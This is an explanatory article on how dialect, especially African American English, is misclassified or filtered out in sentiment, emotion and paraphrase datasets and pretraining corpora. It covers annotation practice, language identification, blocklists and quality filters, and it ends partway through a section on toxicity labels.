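# Dialect, sociolect and cultural bias in sentiment and paraphrase datasets

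## Language varieties, sentiment labels and paraphrase labels

Sentiment classifiers are programs that label the feeling or opinion in a text, and paraphrase classifiers predict whether two texts mean the same thing. Developers train both on texts that people have labelled by hand, and most of the English in those texts is close to the standard English of schools and newspapers. The classifiers make more errors on other kinds of English, including African American English, slang and some national varieties. Bias can enter when researchers collect the texts, when annotators label them, and when a classifier learns from the labelled texts.

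### Varieties of English

A variety is a form of a language that a group of speakers shares. Varieties of English differ in grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. All three can show up in writing, even pronunciation, since people on social media often spell words the way they say them. Traditionally, a dialect is the variety of a region. A sociolect is the variety of a social group, such as an age group, a class or a subculture, and a national variety is the English of a country. Australian English, for example, takes its sounds mainly from southern British English but has its own vocabulary. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) uses "dialect" for all three kinds of variety, as does much of the research.

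The line between a dialect and a language is mostly social and political, and no purely linguistic test separates the two. The Linguistic Society of America (1997) makes this point in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, with the example that people call the varieties of Chinese "dialects" although their speakers cannot understand each other, while Swedish and Norwegian count as two languages although their speakers generally can.

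Datasets rarely record which variety an author speaks, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as the country the author posted from. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), which covers reviews from Australia, India and the United Kingdom, warns that not everyone who posts a review in Australia uses Australian English.

Slang is narrower than a dialect because it has no grammar of its own. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, defines it as vivid, colloquial words and phrases that belong to a subculture and have not yet entered the mainstream language. Slang follows the grammar of whatever variety its author is writing, and a sentence can be thoroughly dialectal without any slang.

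Standard American English (SAE) is the variety used in American schools, news and most written corpora (large collections of text). Millions of people in the United States speak African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English, African American Language or Ebonics. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) point out in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American, though the variety has close ties to particular African American communities. Speakers may grow up with AAE or learn it as a second dialect. They may also use an AAE form in one utterance and the SAE form in the next, so a tweet by an AAE speaker may contain no AAE.

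### Why linguists call AAE rule-governed

A language variety is rule-governed if its speakers follow consistent patterns, which a linguist can work out from their speech, and if some sentences are mistakes in that variety, just as others are mistakes in SAE. The Linguistic Society of America described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the labels "slang" and "broken English". The society was responding to a public dispute over the decision by the school board of Oakland, California, to recognise AAE in its teaching.

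The table gives five features that recur in research on AAE and language technology.

| Feature | AAE example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped copula | He nice. | He is nice. |
| Habitual "be" | Sue be singing. | Sue usually sings. |
| Remote-past "been" | Sue BIN singing. | Sue started singing a long time ago and is still singing. |
| Completive "done" | Bruce done left. | Bruce has already left. |
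| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems. | I don't ever have any problems. |

"He nice" comes from ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide with recordings of speakers. The other examples come from the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages. "Done" is written here in ordinary spelling.

The copula is the verb "to be" in forms such as "is" and "are", and AAE has strict rules for dropping it. Speakers can leave out "is" and "are" but not "am", so "I coming over" is not an AAE sentence. Pullum adds that speakers keep the verb when it is negative, in the past tense or stressed, and that it is always stressed at the end of a phrase, as in "Couldn't nobody say what color he is." Russian, Arabic and Hungarian also omit the copula, each under its own rules.

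In AAE, habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly, and outsiders often get it wrong. Pullum criticizes a newspaper column in which William Raspberry, an African American journalist, has an invented taxi driver ask "What you be talkin' 'bout" in the middle of a conversation. That question asks what someone habitually talks about. An AAE speaker asking about the present moment would say "What you talkin' 'bout". Pullum argues that people have to learn the grammar, and that being African American does not guarantee knowing it. The same applies to annotators hired to label AAE text.

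The capitals in "BIN" mark stress, which ordinary spelling usually doesn't show. In AAE, "She BEEN married" means that she has been married for a long time and still is. A reader who takes it for a shortened "She has been married" could conclude that the marriage is over, and would then wrongly say that it differs in meaning from "She is still married".

Completive "done" marks an action as finished, as in "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak", a tweet quoted by Blodgett and colleagues. They found the construction at almost nine times the rate in tweets that their statistical model linked to African American neighbourhoods as in tweets that it linked to white ones. By contrast, AAE shares negative concord with Cockney and many other working-class dialects of English, and standard Italian requires it. In all of these varieties, the extra negative words agree with the first one rather than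 cancelling it.

### Labels for sentiment, emotion and paraphrase

*SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019) defines sentiment classification as detecting whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion, either in general or about a particular thing. Many datasets add a neutral label. SemEval is a series of public contests for programs that analyse meaning. In *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019) supplied 50,333 labelled English tweets for training and 12,284 for testing in that round's main sentiment contest. One example they showed annotators was "Apple releases a new update of its OS", labelled neutral.

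At least five people judged each new tweet on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. If three of five agreed on a label, the organisers used that label. Otherwise they converted the labels to numbers, averaged them and rounded the result. A tweet can therefore be labelled neutral even though nobody chose neutral, for example when two people find it strongly positive and three find it negative to varying degrees.

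Emotion recognition identifies the specific feeling a text expresses. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had raters label 58,009 Reddit comments as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions. Raters labelled "Guilty of doing this tbph" as remorse, for example. At least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases. "Flights from Florida to New York" is not, although it uses the same words as the first. The example comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced a dataset of such near-identical pairs. Five raters judged each pair, and for their experiments Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.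 This makes the labels cleaner but removes the pairs on which readers differ most.

### Training, testing and counting errors

Training works in much the same way for all of these tasks. Developers usually start from a language model such as BERT, a program that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, little of it in AAE. They then train it on labelled examples. For each example, the model computes a score for every possible label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the human label would score slightly higher next time. After many rounds, the developers run the model on a test set of labelled text that was not used in training and count how often its answers match the labels.

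An answer counts as correct here if it matches the annotators' label. If annotators misread AAE in both the training and test sets, a model that reproduces their mistake will score well. The choice of test texts also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on pairs of questions from the website Quora, and it classified more than 90% of the Quora test pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 33% on word-swapped pairs that they made from the same kind of question. Adding about 12,000 of the new pairs to the training data raised that to 85%. The Quora score could not have revealed the weakness because the Quora data contained very few word-swapped pairs.

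Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, also doesn't show which way a model errs. In an invented example, a model reads 100 tweets, 20 of which express anger.

| | Model predicts anger | Model predicts no anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger present | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Anger absent | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The false positive rate is the share of tweets without anger that the model calls angry, here 20/80, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of angry tweets that it misses, 4/20, or 20%. Two further figures go into the F-score. Precision is the share of the model's anger predictions that are right (16/36, or 44%), and recall is the share of angry tweets that it finds (16/20, or 80%). The F-score, or F1, is their harmonic mean:

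F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.44 × 0.80 / (0.44 + 0.80) ≈ 0.57

The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. A model therefore cannot get a high F-score here by labelling every text angry. For tasks with three or more labels, evaluators commonly calculate these figures for each label and average them.

The F-score ignores the 60 tweets that the model correctly did not label as angry, which can mislead anyone comparing two varieties. For example, a second set might contain 100 tweets, of which 50 express anger. If a model finds 40 of those and also labels the other 50 as angry, its precision (40/90), recall (40/50) and F-score are the same as before, but its false positive rate is 100%. Studies of dialect bias therefore need the separate rates. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared false positive rates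 in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* and found that leading emotion models wrongly report anger more than twice as often in tweets with many AAE features as in other tweets.

### Hard texts, misread texts and disputed texts

A model's answer can differ from the human label for reasons unrelated to dialect, such as sarcasm. *Semantic Sentiment Analysis of Twitter Data* (2017) notes that sarcastic tweets often express the opposite of what their words suggest. *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (2019) includes the sarcastic tweet "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday", which is labeled negative. Rewriting this tweet in another dialect would not make it easier to classify.

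Text that a model or an annotator misreads because of its language variety may be clear to someone who knows that variety. Dacon (2022), in *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis*, gives the example "I had a long ass day". Sentiment programs typically treat "ass" as offensive, so they would score the sentence as more negative, but in AAE the word only adds emphasis. Dacon reports no test of this example, but it suggests that this kind of error can be recognised by rewording the text in SAE, here as "I had a very long day", which should make the error go away.

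Speakers of the same variety sometimes disagree about labels. Dorn and colleagues asked African American speakers of AAE to label 406 tweets dense in AAE features. On 42 of them, one person found no trace of an emotion that another found strongly present. Sadness was in dispute 26 times, far more often than any other emotion. This count of 42 probably understates the problem, because about a quarter of the tweets had only one labeller. Among the rest, the share is about 14%. The problem is not peculiar to AAE, since Dorn and colleagues also counted 43 tweets with labels this far apart in the half of their sample with few or no AAE features.

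They resolved such clashes by recording a slight presence of the emotion. A model that labels one of these tweets as having no sadness is therefore scored as wrong, even though one of the two speakers gave the same label. Paraphrase labels have the same problem. The raters in *PAWS* split three to two on whether asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music means the same as asking it with the centuries swapped, and knowledge of dialect would not resolve that disagreement.

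### Where the labels go

Opinion research is the best documented use of sentiment labels. Rosenthal and colleagues cite studies of Twitter in political science, economics, social science and market research, most of which aim to estimate the overall balance of positive and negative tweets. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that total, but if a model's errors on one group's English all run the same way, the estimate of that group's opinion will be off however many tweets are included. Blodgett and colleagues had this use in mind when they warned that sentiment analysis may mischaracterise dialect speakers' opinions or leave them out.

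The evidence on content moderation comes from systems that detect abuse rather than sentiment, though they also learn from texts that people have labelled. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which widely used toxicity detectors disproportionately flagged AAE as offensive, and Joshi and colleagues list a similar result for hate-speech classifiers.

In mental health, Dorn and colleagues describe therapy chatbots as a growing use of emotion recognition, and Joshi and colleagues cite a study that found a performance gap in health monitoring between speakers of the dominant dialect and other speakers. This is evidence of use and unequal performance, but harm to particular patients is an inference.

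The evidence on hiring is weaker. Dorn and colleagues list hiring among the high-stakes applications of emotion recognition but cite no tool that employers use. The closest evidence in the survey by Joshi and colleagues is an experiment in which a language model's judgements of people's employability changed with their dialect. The experiment tested model output, not any employer's software.

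## How collection and filtering leave dialect text out

Dialect text can be left out of both the pretraining corpus and the task dataset. The pretraining corpus is the huge collection of unlabelled text from which a language model first learns, and the task dataset is a much smaller set of labelled examples. Most large pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, which developers then run through a series of filters.

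One well-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how C4's makers cleaned an April 2019 snapshot of the web. They kept only pages that a language identifier rated at least 99% likely to be English. They dropped lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words, and pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a list of banned words. The cleaning reduced about 1.1 billion English pages to 365 million. The punctuation rule probably removes a larger share of casual writing than of edited writing, but Dodge and colleagues measured only the effect of the banned words.

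### Finding AAE in unlabelled text

Researchers use a dialect classifier to count AAE on web pages. The main counts in this section all rely on the one that Blodgett and colleagues built from 59.2 million geotagged tweets, posted in 2013 by 2.8 million users in the United States. For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the racial and ethnic make-up of the surrounding census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 people, and then averaged these figures over all of a user's tweets.

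The model assumes that each word in a tweet comes from one of four vocabularies, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. It starts with a guess for every word and revises the guesses over 300 rounds. In each round, the probability that a word belongs to vocabulary k is proportional to

(frequency of the word in vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10p_k) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of those the model currently places in vocabulary k, and p_k is the census share of group k where the author posts. Blodgett and colleagues chose the constant 10, so in an eleven-word tweet the neighbourhood counts as much as the ten other words together. The tweet's AAE probability is the share of its words that end up in the African American vocabulary. For a text of unknown origin, the model starts with equal weights for the four groups.

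The calculation does not use word order, so it can give a low score to a sentence with AAE grammar but everyday words, and a high score to a list of rappers' names. Blodgett and colleagues checked the scores against grammar. Habitual "be", completive "done" and the future marker "gone" all became more common with rising AAE probability, up to 0.7 to 0.8, and then declined. One possible reason is that tweets in the top tenth of the scale are shorter, averaging 7.1 words against 9.4 overall.

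### Language identification

A language identifier guesses what language a text is in, usually from short sequences of letters. African American English (AAE) spellings such as "iont" (I don't) and "talmbout" (talking about) look little like the standard text these programs are trained on. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) reports that the popular program langid.py classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

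In the earlier study by Blodgett and colleagues, langid.py rejected as non-English 13.2% of tweets from users whose language the dialect classifier linked to African American neighbourhoods, compared with 7.6% for white-aligned users. Nearly all these rejections were mistakes. The researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language.

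The language of a short text is hard to identify in any variety, and the two groups' tweets differ in length, so length alone could explain part of that gap. To control for this, Blodgett and O'Connor sorted tweets into four length bands and drew 2,500 AAE-like and 2,500 white-aligned tweets from each. The table gives the percentage that each program recognised as English, with AAE-like tweets first.

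| Words in tweet | langid.py | IBM Watson | Microsoft Azure | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 68.0 / 70.8 | 62.8 / 77.9 | 87.6 / 94.2 | 54.0 / 73.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 84.6 / 91.6 | 91.9 / 95.7 | 98.5 / 99.6 | 87.5 / 91.5 |
| 11 to 15 | 93.0 / 98.0 | 96.4 / 99.0 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 95.7 / 96.0 |
| More than 15 | 96.2 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

The four programs did worse on AAE-like tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so tweet length doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap matters most for short tweets, because three of the four programs had their largest gap on tweets of five words or fewer, and 41.7% of the AAE-like tweets in the full collection are that short.

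The loss also affects opinion research. Suppose an analyst keeps only the tweets that Twitter labels English and then runs a sentiment classifier. Among the shortest tweets, this filter keeps 54.0% of the AAE-like ones and 73.7% of the white-aligned ones, so AAE speakers' opinions appear 27% less often than they should relative to white speakers' (1 − 54.0/73.7). Even a perfect sentiment classifier would give a skewed result. Testing the classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal the skew, because the test covers only tweets that passed the language filter.

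The programs in the table date from 2017 or earlier. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) reports that language identifiers still struggle with noisy web text, very short texts and closely related varieties, though it does not repeat the AAE comparison. Web pages are much longer than tweets, which should narrow the gap in a corpus like C4. However, C4's 99% threshold is much stricter than requiring only that English be the program's best guess.

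The evidence on national varieties comes from the locations of web pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves and ran ten common filters on them. The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, but others were English text with local names that the identifiers misread. After the researchers controlled for topic and page length, Asian pages still had the lowest English scores of any continent's. They did not examine which variety of English the pages used. Even the text in BESSTIE, a benchmark for Australian, Indian and British English, went through a language filter.

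### Word blocklists

C4's list of banned words was originally meant to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In C4, it was used to filter out offensive pages, and a single match removes the entire page. Dodge and colleagues ran the dialect classifier on C4 with and without this filter and assigned each page to its most probable variety.

C4's blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of the pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned pages. After filtering, 97.8% of the pages in C4 were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted 447,032 AAE pages in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it. This 37% loss is somewhat lower than the first estimate but still about six times the white-aligned rate.

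A filter that matches words deletes a page regardless of who is speaking or why. The list includes a reclaimed slur that, as Dodge and colleagues note, is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. It also includes "sex", so the filter deletes many kinds of pages. When the researchers grouped 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

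The blocklist partly worked. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers to judge a sample of flagged pages, and they found inappropriate or stereotyping text less often after the blocklist was applied than before. But the blocklist also changed which AAE grammar remained. A program that detects 17 grammatical features found the dropped copula ("he running") more often than any other feature before the blocklist was applied, and far less often afterwards. A model trained on C4 is therefore trained on less AAE overall, and on especially little of one of its most common constructions.

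More recent evidence suggests that people would keep most of what such filters flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 list and three other filters on web sentences that mention a gender or a region. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure may not hold for ordinary web text. They also examined whom a sentence mentions, rather than the language variety it is written in.

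### Quality filters

A quality filter scores each page by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. They trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish 240 million words of example good text from 240 million words of Common Crawl. The good text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books, and OpenWebText, a set of web pages popular on Reddit.

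This kind of classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if the phrase points to the reference texts and negative if it points to the general crawl. It adds up the weights for a page and turns the total into a probability:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is how often a phrase occurs on the page, each w is that phrase's weight, and b is a constant. The formula doesn't measure whether a page is true or well argued. Its result depends entirely on the choice of reference texts, which come from a narrow group of writers. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the most common sources are large British and American news organisations.

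To find out whose writing scores well, Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They averaged the scores for each school and compared them with census data for 968 of the schools. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest once the researchers held the others constant. A rise of one percentage point in a school's average score went with any one of the following:

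- a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population
- a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

Together, the school and census factors accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which may disadvantage dialect writing, since much of it is conversational. The filter also gave unreliable news sites about the same scores as reliable ones.

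School newspapers provide little direct evidence about AAE, because a postcode's income is a poor guide to the grammar of its students' articles. Lucy and colleagues found that all ten of their filters kept individuals' pages at a higher rate than organisations' pages. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors and individuals write more casually. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many were product listings. But pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the filters that compare text with a reference collection.

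### How much AAE the corpora contain

Deas and colleagues ran the dialect classifier on 12 pretraining corpora and counted the documents for which AAE was the most probable variety. Asterisks mark estimates from a sample.

| Corpus | Documents | Share flagged as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2* | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
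| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb* | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix* | 3.1 billion | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline* | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

The two extremes fit the idea that filtering matters. RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered pool for developers to select from, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline, so the lowest share they give for an ordinary corpus is RedPajama's 0.007%. They call AAE underrepresented relative to the US population, but it isn't obvious what its share should be. About 13% of Americans are Black, but that is a poor guide to how much AAE people write on the web.

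The classifier's flags are also unreliable on web pages. The three AAE speakers, who had all worked or studied in linguistics or language technology, judged 1,054 flagged texts from C4. They found AAE features in fewer than half of the texts. The share was lowest among the texts where the classifier was most confident.

| AAE probability | Documents in C4 | Share in which speakers found AAE features |
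|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names such as Lil Wayne, as one would expect from a classifier that relies only on words and was trained on tweets. These errors also cast doubt on the common practice of keeping only texts with a probability of 0.8 or more, which many researchers believe are the surest cases.

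Weighted by band size, the speakers' judgements imply that about 42% of these 60,204 documents contain AAE features. If that rate held for every flagged document, C4's overall share would fall from 0.07% to about 0.03%. This is a rough guess, because nearly four in five of the 280,604 flagged documents have a probability below 0.5 and fall outside the table. The true share could also be higher, because the classifier may miss AAE in pages that it assigns to another variety. The published shares are therefore best read as measures of AAE-like vocabulary. Even if C4 held ten times as much AAE as the classifier found, the share would be under 1%. The ranking of the corpora is less certain, because the speakers checked only C4.

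The blocklist comparison has the same weakness, because many of the pages used to calculate the 42% removal rate were not AAE. The speakers found AAE more often in the flagged pages that the blocklist had deleted than in those it had kept, so the blocklist may have removed more than 42% of the real AAE. Classifier error can also distort a measured gap in sentiment accuracy.

### What the AAE in the corpora is like

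Some of the AAE that remains in C4 is a poor sample of how people speak. Deas and colleagues searched the flagged documents for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appear in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. They found matches in about 12% of the documents in C4, and in nearly 15% before the blocklist. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their lyrics collection is incomplete and lines with different spellings don't match. However, a document counts if it shares even one run, so some matches may be ordinary phrases. Lyrics are real AAE, but a model that learns AAE largely from them will be less prepared for a product review or a complaint.

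Other texts imitate AAE. The speakers judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. About 70% of those did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included forum posts and corporate accounts that borrow AAE phrases to sell things, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." Some flagged text was in other varieties, such as a Bible passage in Hawai'i Creole. Together with the 42% above, the 51% figure suggests that only about a fifth of the documents in the table are AAE by a likely native speaker.

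The speakers also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much less reliable than the others because the speakers agreed far less on them. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.75 for whether a text contained AAE, 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. The stereotype figure is therefore an average of three personal opinions. Deas and colleagues expected this disagreement and deliberately left both terms undefined because they wanted each speaker's own view.

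### Filters tested on AAE text

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on AAE. From RedPajama-v2, they took 235,490 documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8 and an equal number classified as white-aligned with equal confidence. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents lower scores. Two of the other three were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text, so a preference for Wikipedia-like writing does not always lead to lower scores for AAE.

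This result has three limitations. The AAE set was selected with a probability cut-off of 0.8, and speakers found AAE in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range, so the set may contain many lists of search terms, which a filter should reject. Length may also have affected the scores, because the AAE documents averaged 510 words against 785, and in the school newspaper study, doubling an opinion piece's length raised its quality score by 9 points. Finally, the test compares average scores and does not show how many documents each filter would remove in practice.

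A second test avoided the classifier's errors on web text by using known sources of AAE: transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the lyrics and the tweets, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. The filters therefore tend to favour natural speech, the kind of AAE that is rare on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. This test had no matching SAE conversations, so it can't show whether the filters penalise text for being in dialect.

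The source of text also affects the balance of national varieties. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and found that the American form dominates in all six pretraining corpora they examined. In C4, American spellings make up 75% of the total and British spellings 25%. This imbalance is far smaller than the one for AAE, but the comparison leaves out the grammar and vocabulary of Indian and Nigerian English. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 51.3% of the pages in C4 are hosted in the United States, and that India hosts 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures understate how much text comes from people in India and Nigeria.

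Dodge and colleagues argue that models will perform poorly on text from groups whose pages the filters remove. This is plausible, but neither they nor Deas and colleagues tested it by training models with and without the missing text.

### Where the task datasets come from

A developer could make up for some of the missing text by training on labelled examples in many varieties, but the standard task datasets don't seem to contain many. The last column of the table is an inference from the source of the text.

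| Dataset | Task | Source of the text | Likely authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | Sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes | Mostly professional critics |
| IMDB | Sentiment | User reviews on the film website IMDb | Film fans |
| Sentiment140 | Sentiment | Tweets from 2009 containing emoticons | Early Twitter users |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | Sentence pairs from online news | Journalists |
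| QQP | Paraphrase | Questions on Quora | Quora users |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | Reworded sentences from QQP and Wikipedia | Quora users and Wikipedia editors |
| STS-B | Similarity | News headlines, image captions and forum posts | Journalists, caption writers and forum users |
| Twitter paraphrase corpora | Paraphrase | Tweets on the same topic or with the same link | Twitter users, including news outlets |

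Professional editing makes dialect unlikely in MRPC and in the headlines of STS-B, and most reviews by critics are in standard English too. The amount of dialect in user-written datasets is harder to judge. Sentiment140 may contain a fair amount of AAE, because Blodgett and O'Connor note that African Americans were markedly over-represented among Twitter's early users. But any tweet dataset that was filtered with a program to keep only English has probably lost some of its shortest AAE tweets. Sentiment140 and IMDB take their labels from the writer's own emoticon or star rating, which helps dialect speakers because no annotator can misread the text.

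PAWS included a step that could remove dialect. Human raters accepted, corrected or rejected each new word-swapped sentence before anyone judged the pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that raters corrected 3,626 of the 16,280 sentences based on Quora questions and rejected 1,955. Most corrections were minor, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". A rater who followed SAE rules would also have "corrected" a dropped copula, though Zhang and colleagues mention no such case.

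These datasets also overlap with the pretraining corpora. Dodge and colleagues found 11% of the SST-2 test sentences word for word in C4, along with about 18% of those in STS-B and 2.7% of those in MRPC. A model pretrained on C4 has therefore already been trained on some of the test sentences, though not on their labels, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well it will handle an unfamiliar variety.

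Research on the make-up of paraphrase data has concentrated on kinds of rewording. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning*, define 24 types, from synonyms to changes in word order, and argue that datasets contain too few examples of some. None of the 24 is a change from one variety of English to another. The corpus audits above did not count varieties in the eight sources in the table. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, so it could give a first estimate for the tweets, but it would probably produce false positives on film reviews and news, as it did on C4.

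## How annotators mislabel dialect text

Annotators who label dialect text may not speak the dialect.

### How a label is made

Dataset makers often hire annotators through a crowdsourcing website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for pay. The annotators read guidelines with definitions and examples, then label the texts. Several people label each text, and the makers usually combine their answers into a single label by majority vote.

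Unfamiliarity with a dialect can affect each step of annotation. Recruiters may ignore dialect when choosing annotators, and dataset makers may withhold context that would help an outsider. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* that annotators of one widely used collection of abusive tweets saw the text of each tweet but no profile or conversation. In their guidelines for GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues told raters to choose neutral if they weren't certain of any emotion, so raters could label slang neutral because they didn't understand it.

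Majority voting corrects some mistakes and locks in others. If each of three annotators independently misreads a text with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three annotators independently choose between two labels and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If that chance is 70%, as it might be for an idiom that most annotators don't know, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time, sometimes outvoting the one annotator who understood the text.

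Voting can also hide how little the annotators agreed. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the example of a GoEmotions comment, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters gave five different answers, which included excitement, relief, admiration and gratitude. Approval was the only label two raters shared, so it became the comment's sole label.

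Some of the most direct evidence that dialect affects sentiment labels comes from Arabic. Makers of Arabic datasets commonly assign texts to native speakers at random, whatever dialect each person speaks. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) scored texts from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal) and checked how often all annotators chose the same label. In 8 of 12 datasets for tasks such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech, full agreement became less common as the text became more dialectal.

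Agreement declined most consistently for neutral labels and others that mark something as absent. Keleg and colleagues suggest that a reader has to understand a whole sentence to call it neutral, whereas a single familiar insult may be enough to call it negative. They add that annotators who rely on such cues can agree and still be wrong. They didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they could not test directly whether the disagreement came from annotators who didn't speak the dialect they were labeling.

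### Toxicity labels on AAE tweets

The most detailed evidence on AAE concerns toxicity, a broad term for rude, abusive or hateful language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one released by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017 and the other by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues in 2018. Sap and colleagues estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE, using the dialect classifier described in the previous section, and calculated how that probability correlated with each label on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

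| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | None | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | None | 53,851 | −0.307 |

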